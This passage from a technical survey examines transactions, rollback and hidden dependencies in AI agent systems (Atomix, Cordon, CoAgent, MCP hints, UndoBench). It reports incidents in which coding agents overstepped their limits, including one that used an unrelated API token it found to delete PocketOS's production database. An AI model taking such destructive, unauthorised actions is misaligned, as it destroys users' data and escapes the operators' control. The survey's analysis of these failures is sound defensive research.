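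*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in a simulated shop where four agents tried to cancel or change the same orders. With a lock on each call, the agents broke the shop's rules 4.91 times per run, almost as often as without any lock (4.97). A lock on the whole workflow prevented every violation, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. These waits are short because the test replaced the model's thinking with a brief pause, whereas a real agent can hold a lock for minutes.

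### How Atomix decides when to commit

Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues propose, lets agents work without holding locks while they think, and settles the results afterwards. An adapter, a small program in front of each tool, records which resources a call reads or changes. It also labels the call's effect, which determines what Atomix does with it:

- If the effect is reversible, such as a refundable booking, the call runs immediately and the adapter notes how to cancel it.
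- If Atomix can hold the effect back in storage, such as a change to a local file, it applies the change only at commit.
- If the effect is irreversible, such as an email, the adapter keeps the call back until commit and tells the agent that it is queued.

Each recorded read or effect gets an epoch, a number that increases over time. When all of a transaction's calls have returned, the program that coordinates the agents (the orchestrator) seals the transaction so that nobody can add another read or effect to it. Without sealing, Atomix could approve a transaction before recording every resource it depends on.

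Let *R(T)* be the set of resources that the sealed transaction *T* has read or affected, and let *e(T)* be the highest epoch among its reads and effects. For each resource *r*, Atomix also keeps a number called frontier(*r*). The orchestrator may raise it to *e* only when every transaction on *r* with a commit epoch below *e* has either committed or aborted. *T* may commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e(T)* for every *r* in *R(T)*.

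*T* waits until no earlier transaction can still change anything *T* has used. It doesn't wait for itself, because the frontier depends only on transactions with lower epochs.

This rule puts transactions in order, but *T* may have read a value that an earlier transaction then changed, so Atomix also compares version numbers before committing. If anything *T* read has since changed, Atomix aborts *T* and retries it with new epochs. A developer can add another check at this point, such as whether the total is within budget.

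In the following example, the planner is still changing the trip record, in a transaction with epoch 20, when the booker starts work.

| Epoch | What the booker does | What Atomix does |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Reads the trip record | Notes that it read version 11 |
| 22 | Reserves a refundable hotel | Makes the reservation and notes how to cancel it |
| 23 | Buys a refundable flight | Buys it and notes how to return it |
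| 24 | Enters both bookings in the trip record | Stores the change without applying it |
| 25 | Emails the traveller | Holds the email and reports it as queued |

The orchestrator seals the transaction, so *e(T)* is 25 and *R(T)* contains the trip record, the hotel, the flight and the mailbox. The frontiers of the last three have reached 25. The trip record's frontier is still 20 because the planner hasn't finished, so the booker's transaction has to wait.

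If the planner aborts, the trip record stays at version 11 and the orchestrator raises its frontier to 25. Atomix commits the booker's transaction. It updates the trip record, sends the email and treats both bookings as final.

If the planner commits instead, the frontier also rises to 25, but the record is now at version 12. Atomix aborts the booker's transaction, returns the flight, cancels the hotel, and discards the stored change and the unsent email, so the traveller never hears about the abandoned trip. The booker then starts again from version 12.

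Atomix hides unfinished bookings from other transactions, but the hotel and the airline still saw them, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. If the flight had been non-refundable, Atomix would have held the order back, and the booker would have had to continue without a confirmation number.

### How well Atomix works

On τ-bench retail, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail, some after taking effect. They counted a run as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or other remains. Atomix had clean successes on 57% of 30 tasks, while six of the seven alternatives had them on 0–7%. The seventh, which restores a checkpoint and replays the later steps, reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. In a larger comparison with fewer faults and 114 runs, the two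 were again statistically tied, at 59% for Atomix and 54% for the alternative.

The rate of injected faults was deliberately extreme. Without injected faults, Atomix had a 60% success rate on ten tasks, so most of its remaining failures probably came from the model. The results show that recovery needs some form of careful repetition, though not necessarily Atomix.

The difference from checkpoint replay is clearer for emails and other messages that nobody can unsend. In 500 trials where the transaction should have aborted, Atomix sent no messages, checkpoint replay sent 200 and compensation alone sent 400. In another 500 trials, Atomix sent every message it should have. But two rival methods also sent no invalid messages once the researchers adapted them to the email tool. Atomix's advantage over them was mainly convenience, since it needed about 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 or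 50.

When four agents competed for the same orders, Atomix had no rule violations in 100 runs, and no agent waited for a lock. In a final test that combined faults, competition and irreversible messages, Atomix had the highest share of clean runs, but three alternatives were statistically tied with it. The researchers implemented all of these alternatives themselves inside a common test program, so full commercial products might do better or worse.

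Atomix's guarantees depend on three assumptions. First, every call with an effect must go through an adapter, because Atomix doesn't track shell commands that bypass them. Second, the adapters must list resources and label effects correctly. When the researchers made the adapters list too few resources, 66 of 200 trials broke an invariant, and when they made them mislabel effects, 17 of 200 sent a message too early. Listing too many resources only slowed the system. Third, the orchestrator must raise frontiers at the right time. When it raised them too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order.

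The Atomix prototype runs in a single process. Using it across several machines would require shared frontiers and a copied log, which Mohammadi and colleagues have only sketched. Atomix also can't make two irreversible effects happen together. If it sends one email and the next one fails, it can only record which of them went out.

### Three other designs

Cordon, ACID-Agent and CoAgent address the same problem but differ in what they hold back and what happens after a conflict. ACID-Agent is the data-analysis agent that Sun and colleagues built to test their idea of a transaction.

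| System | What it delays | How it orders work | How it repairs a failure or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Local changes and irreversible effects | By epoch, separately for each resource | Cancels what it can and starts the transaction again |
| Cordon | Local changes and all outside effects | Locks files briefly when applying changes | Discards the private changes and cancels unsent effects |
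| ACID-Agent | Updates to its workspace and memory | Checks each step before the next one uses it | Discards a failed step and retries it |
| CoAgent | Only irreversible effects | Fixes the agents' order at the start | Tells the affected agent, which corrects its own work |

Cordon is the most cautious. It treats a whole task as one transaction and records how each result led to the next. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks harmless by itself, but Cordon can detect that the message derives from a secret and withhold it. Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent committed a violation in all of them. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of the violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed the workflows and the comparison defences, so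 this result probably overstates how well Cordon would work elsewhere.

Cordon also undid failed local work in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Git's restore command took 11 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, mainly because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. Cordon did not reduce the success rate on ordinary tasks. But it holds back every outside action until the commit, so an agent booking a trip would get no confirmation number before then. Cordon is therefore better suited to tasks such as preparing a report.

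ACID-Agent mainly protects an agent from its own failed attempts. A step that fails its checks enters neither the workspace nor the agent's memory, so later steps can't build on it. On 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model, but took more than twice as many coding steps. Isolation accounts for only part of the improvement in score. In one of the six subject areas, letting failed steps into the workspace and memory reduced the score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

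CoAgent notifies agents of conflicts so they can respond. Suppose it places the flight booker before the hotel booker in its order. The hotel booker finds 1,500 euros left and reserves a refundable room for 700. When the flight booker then spends 900, CoAgent notifies the hotel booker, which cancels the room and looks for one costing at most 600. The flight booker never sees the hotel reservation, because the flight booker comes first. If the room were non-refundable, CoAgent would hold the booking back until the flight booker committed.

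Notifications must go in one direction. Suppose one agent sets the hotel budget to half the flight budget, and another sets the flight budget to half the hotel budget. If each responds to the other's changes, both numbers keep shrinking and the agents never finish. With a fixed order, the first agent makes its change once and the second adjusts to it.

Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with two standard database methods on ten pairs of conflicting tasks. Two-phase locking makes each agent keep its locks until it commits. Optimistic control lets agents work freely but makes an agent start again if another agent has changed the data it read.

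| Method | Speed compared with running one agent at a time | Token cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Agent misjudged a notification in 5% of runs |

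A deadlock occurs when two agents each wait for a lock that the other holds. Agents are prone to this because they read a lot before they write anything. The task pairs were chosen to conflict, and the standard methods would waste less work with fewer conflicts.

CoAgent keeps almost all the speed of uncoordinated agents, but its proof of serialisability assumes that the model always recognises when a change affects the agent's plan. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, misjudged 5% of notifications, and a stronger one might do better. For payments, a rule in the runtime is still safer than a model's judgement.

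### Can an agent negotiate in private?

A booker that bargains with a hotel seems unable to work in isolation. Suppose it asks the hotel to lower the price from 700 euros to 600. If the runtime holds the message back until commit, the hotel can't answer. Giving the booker a private copy doesn't help either, because the copy can't include the hotel's manager. If three branches try three different offers, the same manager receives all of them.

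This objection is correct about the messages, and no design described here avoids it. Each offer is a small commit, and the runtime should check it as carefully as any other irreversible action. But the other components don't need to see the negotiation. The booker can keep the provisional price out of the trip record until the hotel confirms it, so the notifier doesn't announce it and the planner doesn't spend the savings. The runtime can also let only one component negotiate with a given hotel at a time, which prevents contradictory offers.

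The booker can describe its offer as subject to finding a flight, which makes the offer easier to withdraw, but the hotel will still have learned that the traveller was willing to pay 600 euros. Confinement is more useful than hiding here, because a component can't reveal information it was never given. If the planner gives the booker only the next offer, the booker can't disclose the full budget, even if the hotel's agent asks for it. The drawback is that the booker has to go back to the planner before every new offer.

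## Hidden dependencies and undeclared side effects

Isolation protects only the data that a component is declared to use. If the booker also relies on something undeclared, no lock, version check or commit rule covers it.

A hidden dependency is something a component relies on or changes that appears in neither its interface nor its checkpoint. The interface consists of the tool names, arguments and descriptions available to the model and other components. Suppose the hotel's server quotes prices in whichever currency a client last selected. A search tool that takes only a city and a date then has a hidden dependency on that currency setting, and rolling back the booker doesn't reset the setting.

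An undeclared side effect is a change that a tool makes without declaring it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares the effects a tool's description claims, Ψ_claim, with the effects its code has, Ψ_act. The undeclared effects are those in Ψ_act but not in Ψ_claim, written Ψ_act \ Ψ_claim. For example, if a tool that claims only to look up hotel prices also creates a customer profile, creating the profile is an undeclared effect.

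### Five kinds of hidden dependency

| Kind | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | The booker and the company's expense program use the same airline login | Revoking the login to stop the booker also stops the expense program |
| Session settings at a remote service | The booker switches the hotel's server to dollars | After a rollback, the booker reads dollar prices as euros |
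| Background processes | The booker starts a script that writes the lowest fare to the trip record every minute | The script keeps changing the record while the booker is paused |
| Caches and agent memory | The planner notes in its long-term memory that the hotel is booked | A rollback that leaves the note in place makes the planner skip the hotel |
| Backups stored with the data | The copies of the trip database are on the same disk as the original | Deleting the disk leaves nothing to restore |

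Session settings are easy to overlook because they make tools look simpler. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, describes a tool that selects an environment, such as production or staging, and a second tool that reads the last 100 log entries without naming an environment. If two calls select different environments, the logs returned depend on which selection came last. A checkout tool without arguments is worse, because a person asked to approve the call can't see which shopping cart's contents it will buy.

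The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tool servers, used to have sessions but never defined how long they lasted. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session for as long as they ran. A shopping cart tied to the session would therefore disappear between calls in ChatGPT and be shared by every conversation in those desktop programs. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, only 2.5% tied their own application data to a session.

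A July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions. A server that needs to keep a cart between calls now returns an identifier (a handle), which the model includes in later calls. This makes the dependency visible, but it also puts the handle in the conversation, where compaction can drop it. Rolling the conversation back to before the cart existed also removes the handle but leaves the cart on the server. Alexander suggests that servers offer a tool that lists what the model has created, which would help in both cases.

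### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match.
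2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that authorises a program's requests, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production data. The database was gone within nine seconds. As far as Crane could tell, its recent backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, were gone too.

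Press accounts confuse some details. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but it is another company's product. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer had given the model access to production and that the agent deleted production code. Statements from the founder and the host establish that Railway was the host and that the agent deleted data. They also establish that the token belonged to PocketOS and was on the company's own machine, but that nobody had given it to the agent for this task.

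The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and wrote that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab lists narrower types of token that work only in one workspace, project or environment. But he concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious, which supports Crane's complaint that nothing warned him.

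Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Leib reports that Crane announced on Sunday, 26 April, that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps additional copies at another site in case of disasters, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Any data that customers entered into the older copy in the meantime presumably had to be merged by hand.

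Several dependencies contributed to the loss, and each was hidden from different people:

| Dependency | Who knew | Hidden from |
|---|---|---|
| The token for domains could also delete volumes | Railway | Crane |
| The volume held production data | PocketOS | The agent, by its own later account |
| Deleting a volume deletes its backups | Railway | Crane, apparently |
| Requests through the API took effect at once, while the dashboard waited 48 hours | Some Railway staff | Crane, and apparently Railway's chief executive |
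| Railway kept copies at another site | Some Railway staff | Crane |

Railway had documented the third of these facts in *Backups*, which lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among its caveats. Its staff also knew about the missing delay, which an employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. The chief executive nevertheless told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The evidence about the agent is weaker. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's explanation of an earlier action is new text, not a record of why it acted.

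Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and also delays deleting the backups. These safeguards cover the loss of a volume but not a command that empties the database inside it, as a reply in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* points out. To recover from such a command, Railway offers an optional archive of the database's log, kept in separate storage, which lets a customer restore the database to any moment the archive covers.

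### Separating what happened from what the runtime knows

Trofimov and Novikov ask what a tool would have to reveal for a runtime to prevent such inconsistencies. They describe a run as an effect history, which keeps events in the world apart from the runtime's observations of them. An effect either happened or did not, whereas "unknown" describes only the runtime. In the following run, the airline's reply gets lost:

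| Step | In the world | What the runtime has observed |
|---|---|---|
| The booker orders a flight | The airline issues a ticket | Unknown |
| The booker reserves a hotel | The hotel reserves a room | Confirmed |
| The runtime aborts the trip and cancels the hotel | The hotel releases the room | Hotel cancelled, flight still unknown |

An effect survives if it happened and nothing has neutralised it. The history also records which effects depended on which others, and whether each workflow committed or aborted. If a workflow commits, all the effects it required should have taken place, and if it aborts, none of its effects should survive. This run breaks the second rule because the ticket survives, although no tool reported an error.

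Trofimov and Novikov derive eight anomalies from this model. Three arise when the runtime repeats an action with an unknown outcome, assumes it succeeded or compensates for it blindly, and preventing them requires, respectively, a tool that recognises repeats, one that gives a definite answer about the outcome (and can commit together with other tools), and one that settles the outcome before any compensation. The other five can occur even if the runtime knows every outcome:

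| Anomaly | Example | What the tool has to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons the trip but a non-refundable ticket remains | A way to hold the effect back or neutralise it |
| Premature externalisation | An agent sends a job offer before the manager has approved it | A price quote, a trial run or a provisional hold that expires |
| Contaminated speculation | One branch announces a hotel that another branch reserved and then cancelled | Identifiers that show what depends on what, and control over the commit |
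| Conflicting externalisation | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates based on the same version | A statement of which actions commute, or a mediator that puts them in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

Railway's 48-hour delay works like a provisional hold, because the customer can withdraw the deletion before it becomes final.

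No runtime that only calls tools and reads their replies can handle reactions by outsiders or lost requests that never get a definite answer, both discussed earlier. Such a runtime also can't handle two irreversible actions that conflict, since nobody can repair the result and something has to put them in order beforehand. Nor can it make irreversible actions at several companies take effect together unless the companies take part in a common commit. Trofimov and Novikov argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work.

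They also compared six agent systems, including Atomix, Cordon and CoAgent, and found that none covers all eight anomalies. The systems that offer protection rely on labels that their own developers attach to each tool, so other systems can't reuse those labels. The catalogue also assumes that the labels are true. It shows what tools should declare but doesn't help anyone find a false declaration, such as an irreversible tool that its author labelled reversible.

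### What tools declare today

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four hints, which it calls annotations, to each tool. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post by the standard's maintainers explains them:

| Hint | Meaning of "true" | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
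| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or services | True |

A client can use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, and their default values mark an unlabelled tool as dangerous. But a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so under the protocol, clients must not trust the hints unless they trust the server.

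Even a truthful hint leaves out most of what a runtime needs for recovery. If an airline marks its order tool as idempotent, the booker learns that it may repeat an order, but the hint doesn't supply an idempotency key. No hint covers how to check an outcome, how to cancel, which actions commute or who can see the result. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the hints partly express one of the eight capabilities and don't express the other seven.

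To find out how servers use the hints, they took a snapshot of the protocol's official registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tool lists. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, giving 98,291 tools in total. One publisher, Pipeworx, published 44,227 of the tools (45%) and set all four hints on every one, so the overall figures look much better than those for the other publishers.

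| Share of tools with | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hint | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive hint that applies, true or false | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A warning that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Servers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools they also marked as read-only, where it has no meaning. That leaves about 3,000 tools with a real warning. A tool that looks up the weather, for example, has nothing to warn about, so the low number doesn't by itself show that authors are hiding anything. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so they couldn't compare the hints with what the tools do. The unlabelled tools are the clearer problem, because a client that followed the defaults would ask for confirmation before using any of them, and people who keep approving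 harmless calls will probably stop reading the requests.

Better hints would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API with a shell command and never received a tool description.

### Tasks and the July 2026 revision

The protocol also has tasks, for calls that take a long time. The server immediately returns an identifier, which the client uses to fetch the result later. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to store the task before returning the identifier, and recommends that clients save the identifier so that they can continue after a crash. If the booker's flight order is a task, a resumed booker can check whether the order went through.

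But the server alone decides whether a call becomes a task. If the connection drops before the task's identifier arrives, the booker doesn't know whether a task exists. Servers may also delete a task after its stated lifetime. Cancelling a task, like cancelling an ordinary call, doesn't guarantee that the work stops. Trofimov and Novikov note that tasks include no idempotency key, compensation or commit.

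A new version of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026, one day after the census. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints, and its *Tools* (2026) still describes them as optional. The Model Context Protocol group working on proposals for richer hints and for a check before each call lists those proposals as drafts. The new version moved tasks to an optional extension and removed the command for listing them, so a client that has lost a task's identifier can no longer use that command to find it.

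The new version also changes how clients recover from a broken reply stream. Previously, they could reconnect and receive the messages they had missed, but now they have to send the request again under a new request number. Resending a flight order is safe only if the tool accepts an idempotency key among its arguments.

### Ways to find hidden dependencies

Tool authors can declare what their tools use and change, which is the only way to describe effects inside a remote service before they happen. A cart identifier passed as an argument is one such declaration, and the runtime can check it on every call. But authors make mistakes, their declarations go out of date when the code changes, and an incomplete declaration can break invariants, as it did in the tests of Atomix. A correct declaration also has to reach whoever makes the decision, and Railway's caveat about backups apparently did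 not.

Tracing at the operating-system level doesn't rely on authors to declare side effects. It often uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to watch network and kernel events and link them to the model's messages, without changing the agent. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks which process used which file, and *AgentLoupe* (2026) attaches causal labels to kernel events.

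Tracing would find the booker's background script and the file where the planner keeps its memory. At PocketOS, it could have shown the agent opening an unrelated file and then contacting Railway. It would not have shown what the token was allowed to do or where Railway kept the backups, because that information was on Railway's systems. A trace also includes many files that did not affect the agent's decision, and it records a deletion only after the agent has sent the request.

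A runtime can also infer dependencies from past runs, as in the study by Mraz and colleagues. For instance, if the booker fails whenever another component hasn't run first, the runtime can infer that the booker depends on that component. Because this method uses the results of runs, it can reveal dependencies on remote services. It can also produce false dependencies. If the notifier has always run after the hotel search, the runtime may infer that the notifier needs the search.

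The main weakness of inferring dependencies from past runs is that it can miss rare ones. A dependency that matters in 1 of 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 runs. Other dependencies can't appear until the set-up changes. Madabhushi notes that session data kept in one server's memory works until the operator adds a second server, after which each later request has a one-in-two chance of reaching the wrong server. PocketOS's token had presumably been used only to change domains, so no earlier run would have shown that it could delete a volume.

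An operator can get better evidence by removing something in a test environment and trying to recover. Deleting a spare volume would have shown Crane within minutes that its backups were no longer available. An operator can hardly run the same test on an airline's booking system.

Operators can limit the damage from undiscovered dependencies by restricting credentials. The restriction has to cover what a token can do as well as where it works. The narrower Railway tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited by workspace, project or environment, so a token for managing production domains could presumably still delete the production volume. Crane asks for tokens limited by operation as well. If the agent's token could only change domains, Railway would have rejected its deletion request, even though neither Crane nor the agent knew what else the deletion would destroy.

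## Why tested behaviour differs from deployed behaviour

An agent can pass every test and still buy two tickets the first time its machine crashes in real use. Tests of recovery mislead developers for four main reasons:

- The tests contain no faults, so the recovery code never runs.
- They replace outside services with stand-ins, which tolerate things that the real services don't.
- The program, the model or the data format changes between saving a run and resuming it.
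- A component takes the real environment for a test one, or test data for real data.

### Tests without faults

Most collections of agent tests measure whether an agent completes a task when nothing goes wrong. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) examined how well such a score predicts recovery in *UndoBench*. They wrote 36 tasks in eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging, and kept 12 for the final test. Each trial paired two runs with the same task, model and random seed, a number that fixes the random choices. One run was undisturbed. In the other, a service carried out a request but its reply never arrived.

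For each pair *i*, let *Cᵢ* be 1 if the undisturbed run succeeded and *Fᵢ* be 1 if the run with the fault did, and otherwise 0. A run succeeded only if it left no duplicate or missing effects. The recovery rate is then

Σ *CᵢFᵢ* / Σ *Cᵢ*.

This leaves out tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway, which would otherwise make its recovery look worse than it is.

The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, for 2,880 pairs. The agents succeeded in 2,406 of them (83.5%) without a fault. They succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406 (46.7%) with the fault.

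This weakness would be hard to detect in an ordinary test. Suppose a reply is lost on one trip in 200. Of 10,000 trips that the agent could otherwise complete, 50 would be affected and about 27 of those would go wrong. The success rate would fall only from 100% to 99.7%, but many of the 27 travellers would have paid twice.

Sah and colleagues compared three ways of recovering:

| Method after an error | Recovered | Trials with a duplicate |
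|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local log of calls, then repeat | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The local log made little difference because it couldn't show whether the service had acted. The keys were of limited help because only three of the twelve services checked them. On those three, the agents recovered every time and left no duplicates. Another three couldn't produce duplicates with or without keys. Git, for example, rejects a second tag with the same name. The remaining six ignored the keys. Five of them produced a duplicate in all 400 of their trials, and the sixth did so in 36 of 80.

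With only twelve tasks, the advantage of keys over plain repetition was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, Sah and colleagues made all twelve services check keys. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had called any tool.

That experiment used two commercial models, which had also repeated the main study:

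| Model | Success without a fault | Recovered by repeating | Trials with a duplicate when repeating | Recovered with keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Llama models | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

The commercial models recovered only about half as often as the small ones when they repeated the call. Neither commercial model is among the strongest available. In Li's tests, the strongest models rarely caused a duplicate when only the reply was missing. But the repetition in UndoBench followed a fixed rule, so a more careful model would presumably have had less opportunity to prevent duplicates there.

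The timing of the fault affected the results more than the method did. Sah and colleagues tested faults at three moments on four tasks in which one action makes several changes, again with the commercial models. They also added a method that looks up the outcome of an action before repeating it.

| Method | Fault before the service acts | Fault halfway through | Reply lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
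| Repeat the call | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Repeat it with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then repeat if necessary | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Checking helped the agent complete a half-finished action in only one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent found that a new version of a service was already running and directed traffic to it. In the Git task, the interrupted command left a lock file that the agent had no permitted way to remove. A developer who tests only for lost replies would miss such failures.

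### Stand-ins that forgive

A developer can't buy a thousand real flights to test the booker, so the tests use a program that imitates the airline. Such a stand-in usually behaves better than the airline does:

| Stand-in | Real service | Failure that the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers every key until the test ends | Deletes keys after a day | A booker that resumes after a weekend buys a second ticket |
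| Lists a new booking at once | Lists it a minute later | The booker checks, finds nothing and orders again |
| Accepts every cancellation | Refuses after 18:00 | A compensation fails and the traveller keeps a useless hotel room |
| Always charges the same price | Raises its fares | A resumed booker exceeds the budget |

UndoBench has this limitation too. It uses local databases, a local copy of Git and imitations of commercial services such as Stripe. Each keeps its list of used keys for only one run, and Sah and colleagues didn't test whether the list survives a restart of the service.

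The choice of faults can also make a test too lenient. In seven of the twelve tasks with lost replies, the method that checks first had no way to look up the outcome, so it did nothing more. It was still counted as recovered every time the agent could do the task, because the service had always carried out the request. If some requests had been lost instead, those actions would never have happened.

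A better stand-in behaves as badly as the real service's documentation allows. If the airline promises to keep keys for 24 hours, the stand-in should delete them after 24 hours and one second of simulated time. It still can't reproduce the airline's undocumented behaviour.

### Versions that change during a pause

A trip that waits three days for approval may resume in different software. Even if the checkpoint is intact, the new software may interpret it differently:

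| What changed | What can happen to the booker |
|---|---|
| Model | The new model reads the old conversation and treats a flight under discussion as one the traveller has approved |
| Prompt | A new rule allows only refundable fares, but the booker has already bought a non-refundable flight |
| Tool definition | The hotel tool now expects a price per night, but the saved call contains the price of the whole stay |
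| Data format | The new program stores the budget in cents and reads the old 1,500 euros as 15 |

If a new version of a booking agent reads a saved budget of 1,500 euros as 1,500 cents, the agent has only 15 euros to spend and cannot buy anything. Rolling back is more dangerous, because if the new version saves the budget as 150,000 cents and an operator then restores the old version, the agent reads it as 150,000 euros. Developers can avoid both errors by changing the format in two releases. The first reads both formats but still writes the old one, and the second writes the new one. After a rollback from the second release to the first, the agent can still read every record.

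One of the two main ways durable-execution systems handle program changes is to tie each run to the version that started it and keep that version available until the run ends. Temporal and DBOS both support this. It is the simpler method, but a version with a known bug stays in use until every run that started on it has ended.

Alternatively, one program can contain both the old steps and the new ones. Suppose a developer adds a seat check before the flight purchase. In Temporal, the program determines at that point whether the change applies to the current run. If the run is reaching the point for the first time, it takes the new path and Temporal adds an entry to the run's record. If the record already goes past the point without that entry, the run takes the old path, so the replay still matches. The developer can delete the old steps only after every old run has ended.

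Neither method fully covers the model. The engine can reuse recorded outputs to preserve earlier decisions, but later decisions need a live model, and the provider may have withdrawn the old one. Operators should therefore test the new model on saved, half-finished runs as well as on fresh tasks. They should test a new agent framework the same way, because Khan found very different recovery behaviour between frameworks.

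The model can even change without a pause. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that in August 2026, Claude Fable wrote a script to clean up temporary files for the developer Sebastien Guillemot. When Fable began a safety review of the script, Anthropic's software judged the work risky and switched to Claude Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran the safety test, which deleted 700 gigabytes of Guillemot's data, including a week's work. The switch may have contributed, but nobody has shown that Fable would have avoided the mistake.

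### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of mixed versions is much older than AI agents. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because one of its servers was running old code. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US market regulator's order on the case, it happened as follows:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using an order-handling function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
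2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and no second person checked.
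5. On 1 August, customer orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Testing the new code alone could not have revealed the problem, because that code worked and the failure occurred only when new orders reached a server still running the old code.

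Knight's attempt to roll back made matters worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, where Power Peg remained installed. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started there too. In the terms used for agents, the recovery boundary contained the program but not the orders. The rollback would have been safe only if the orders had also gone back to their old form, or if Knight had first disconnected the system from the market. Its technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect.

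The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

An agent system can fail if a developer reuses a field in shared state for a new purpose. Suppose the old booking agent treats `confirmed` in the trip record as the traveller's permission to buy, but the new planner sets it when the airline has confirmed a purchase. If an old booking agent is still running, it reads the airline's confirmation as permission and buys the flight again. A new field name would avoid this.

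### Mistaking one environment for another

In late July 2026, a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a website's live database within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates this to 28 July and lists three reports, but two of them appear to retell the developer's own Reddit post. One of those two places the event in early August, which can't be right because the Russian news site SecurityLab covered it on 30 July.

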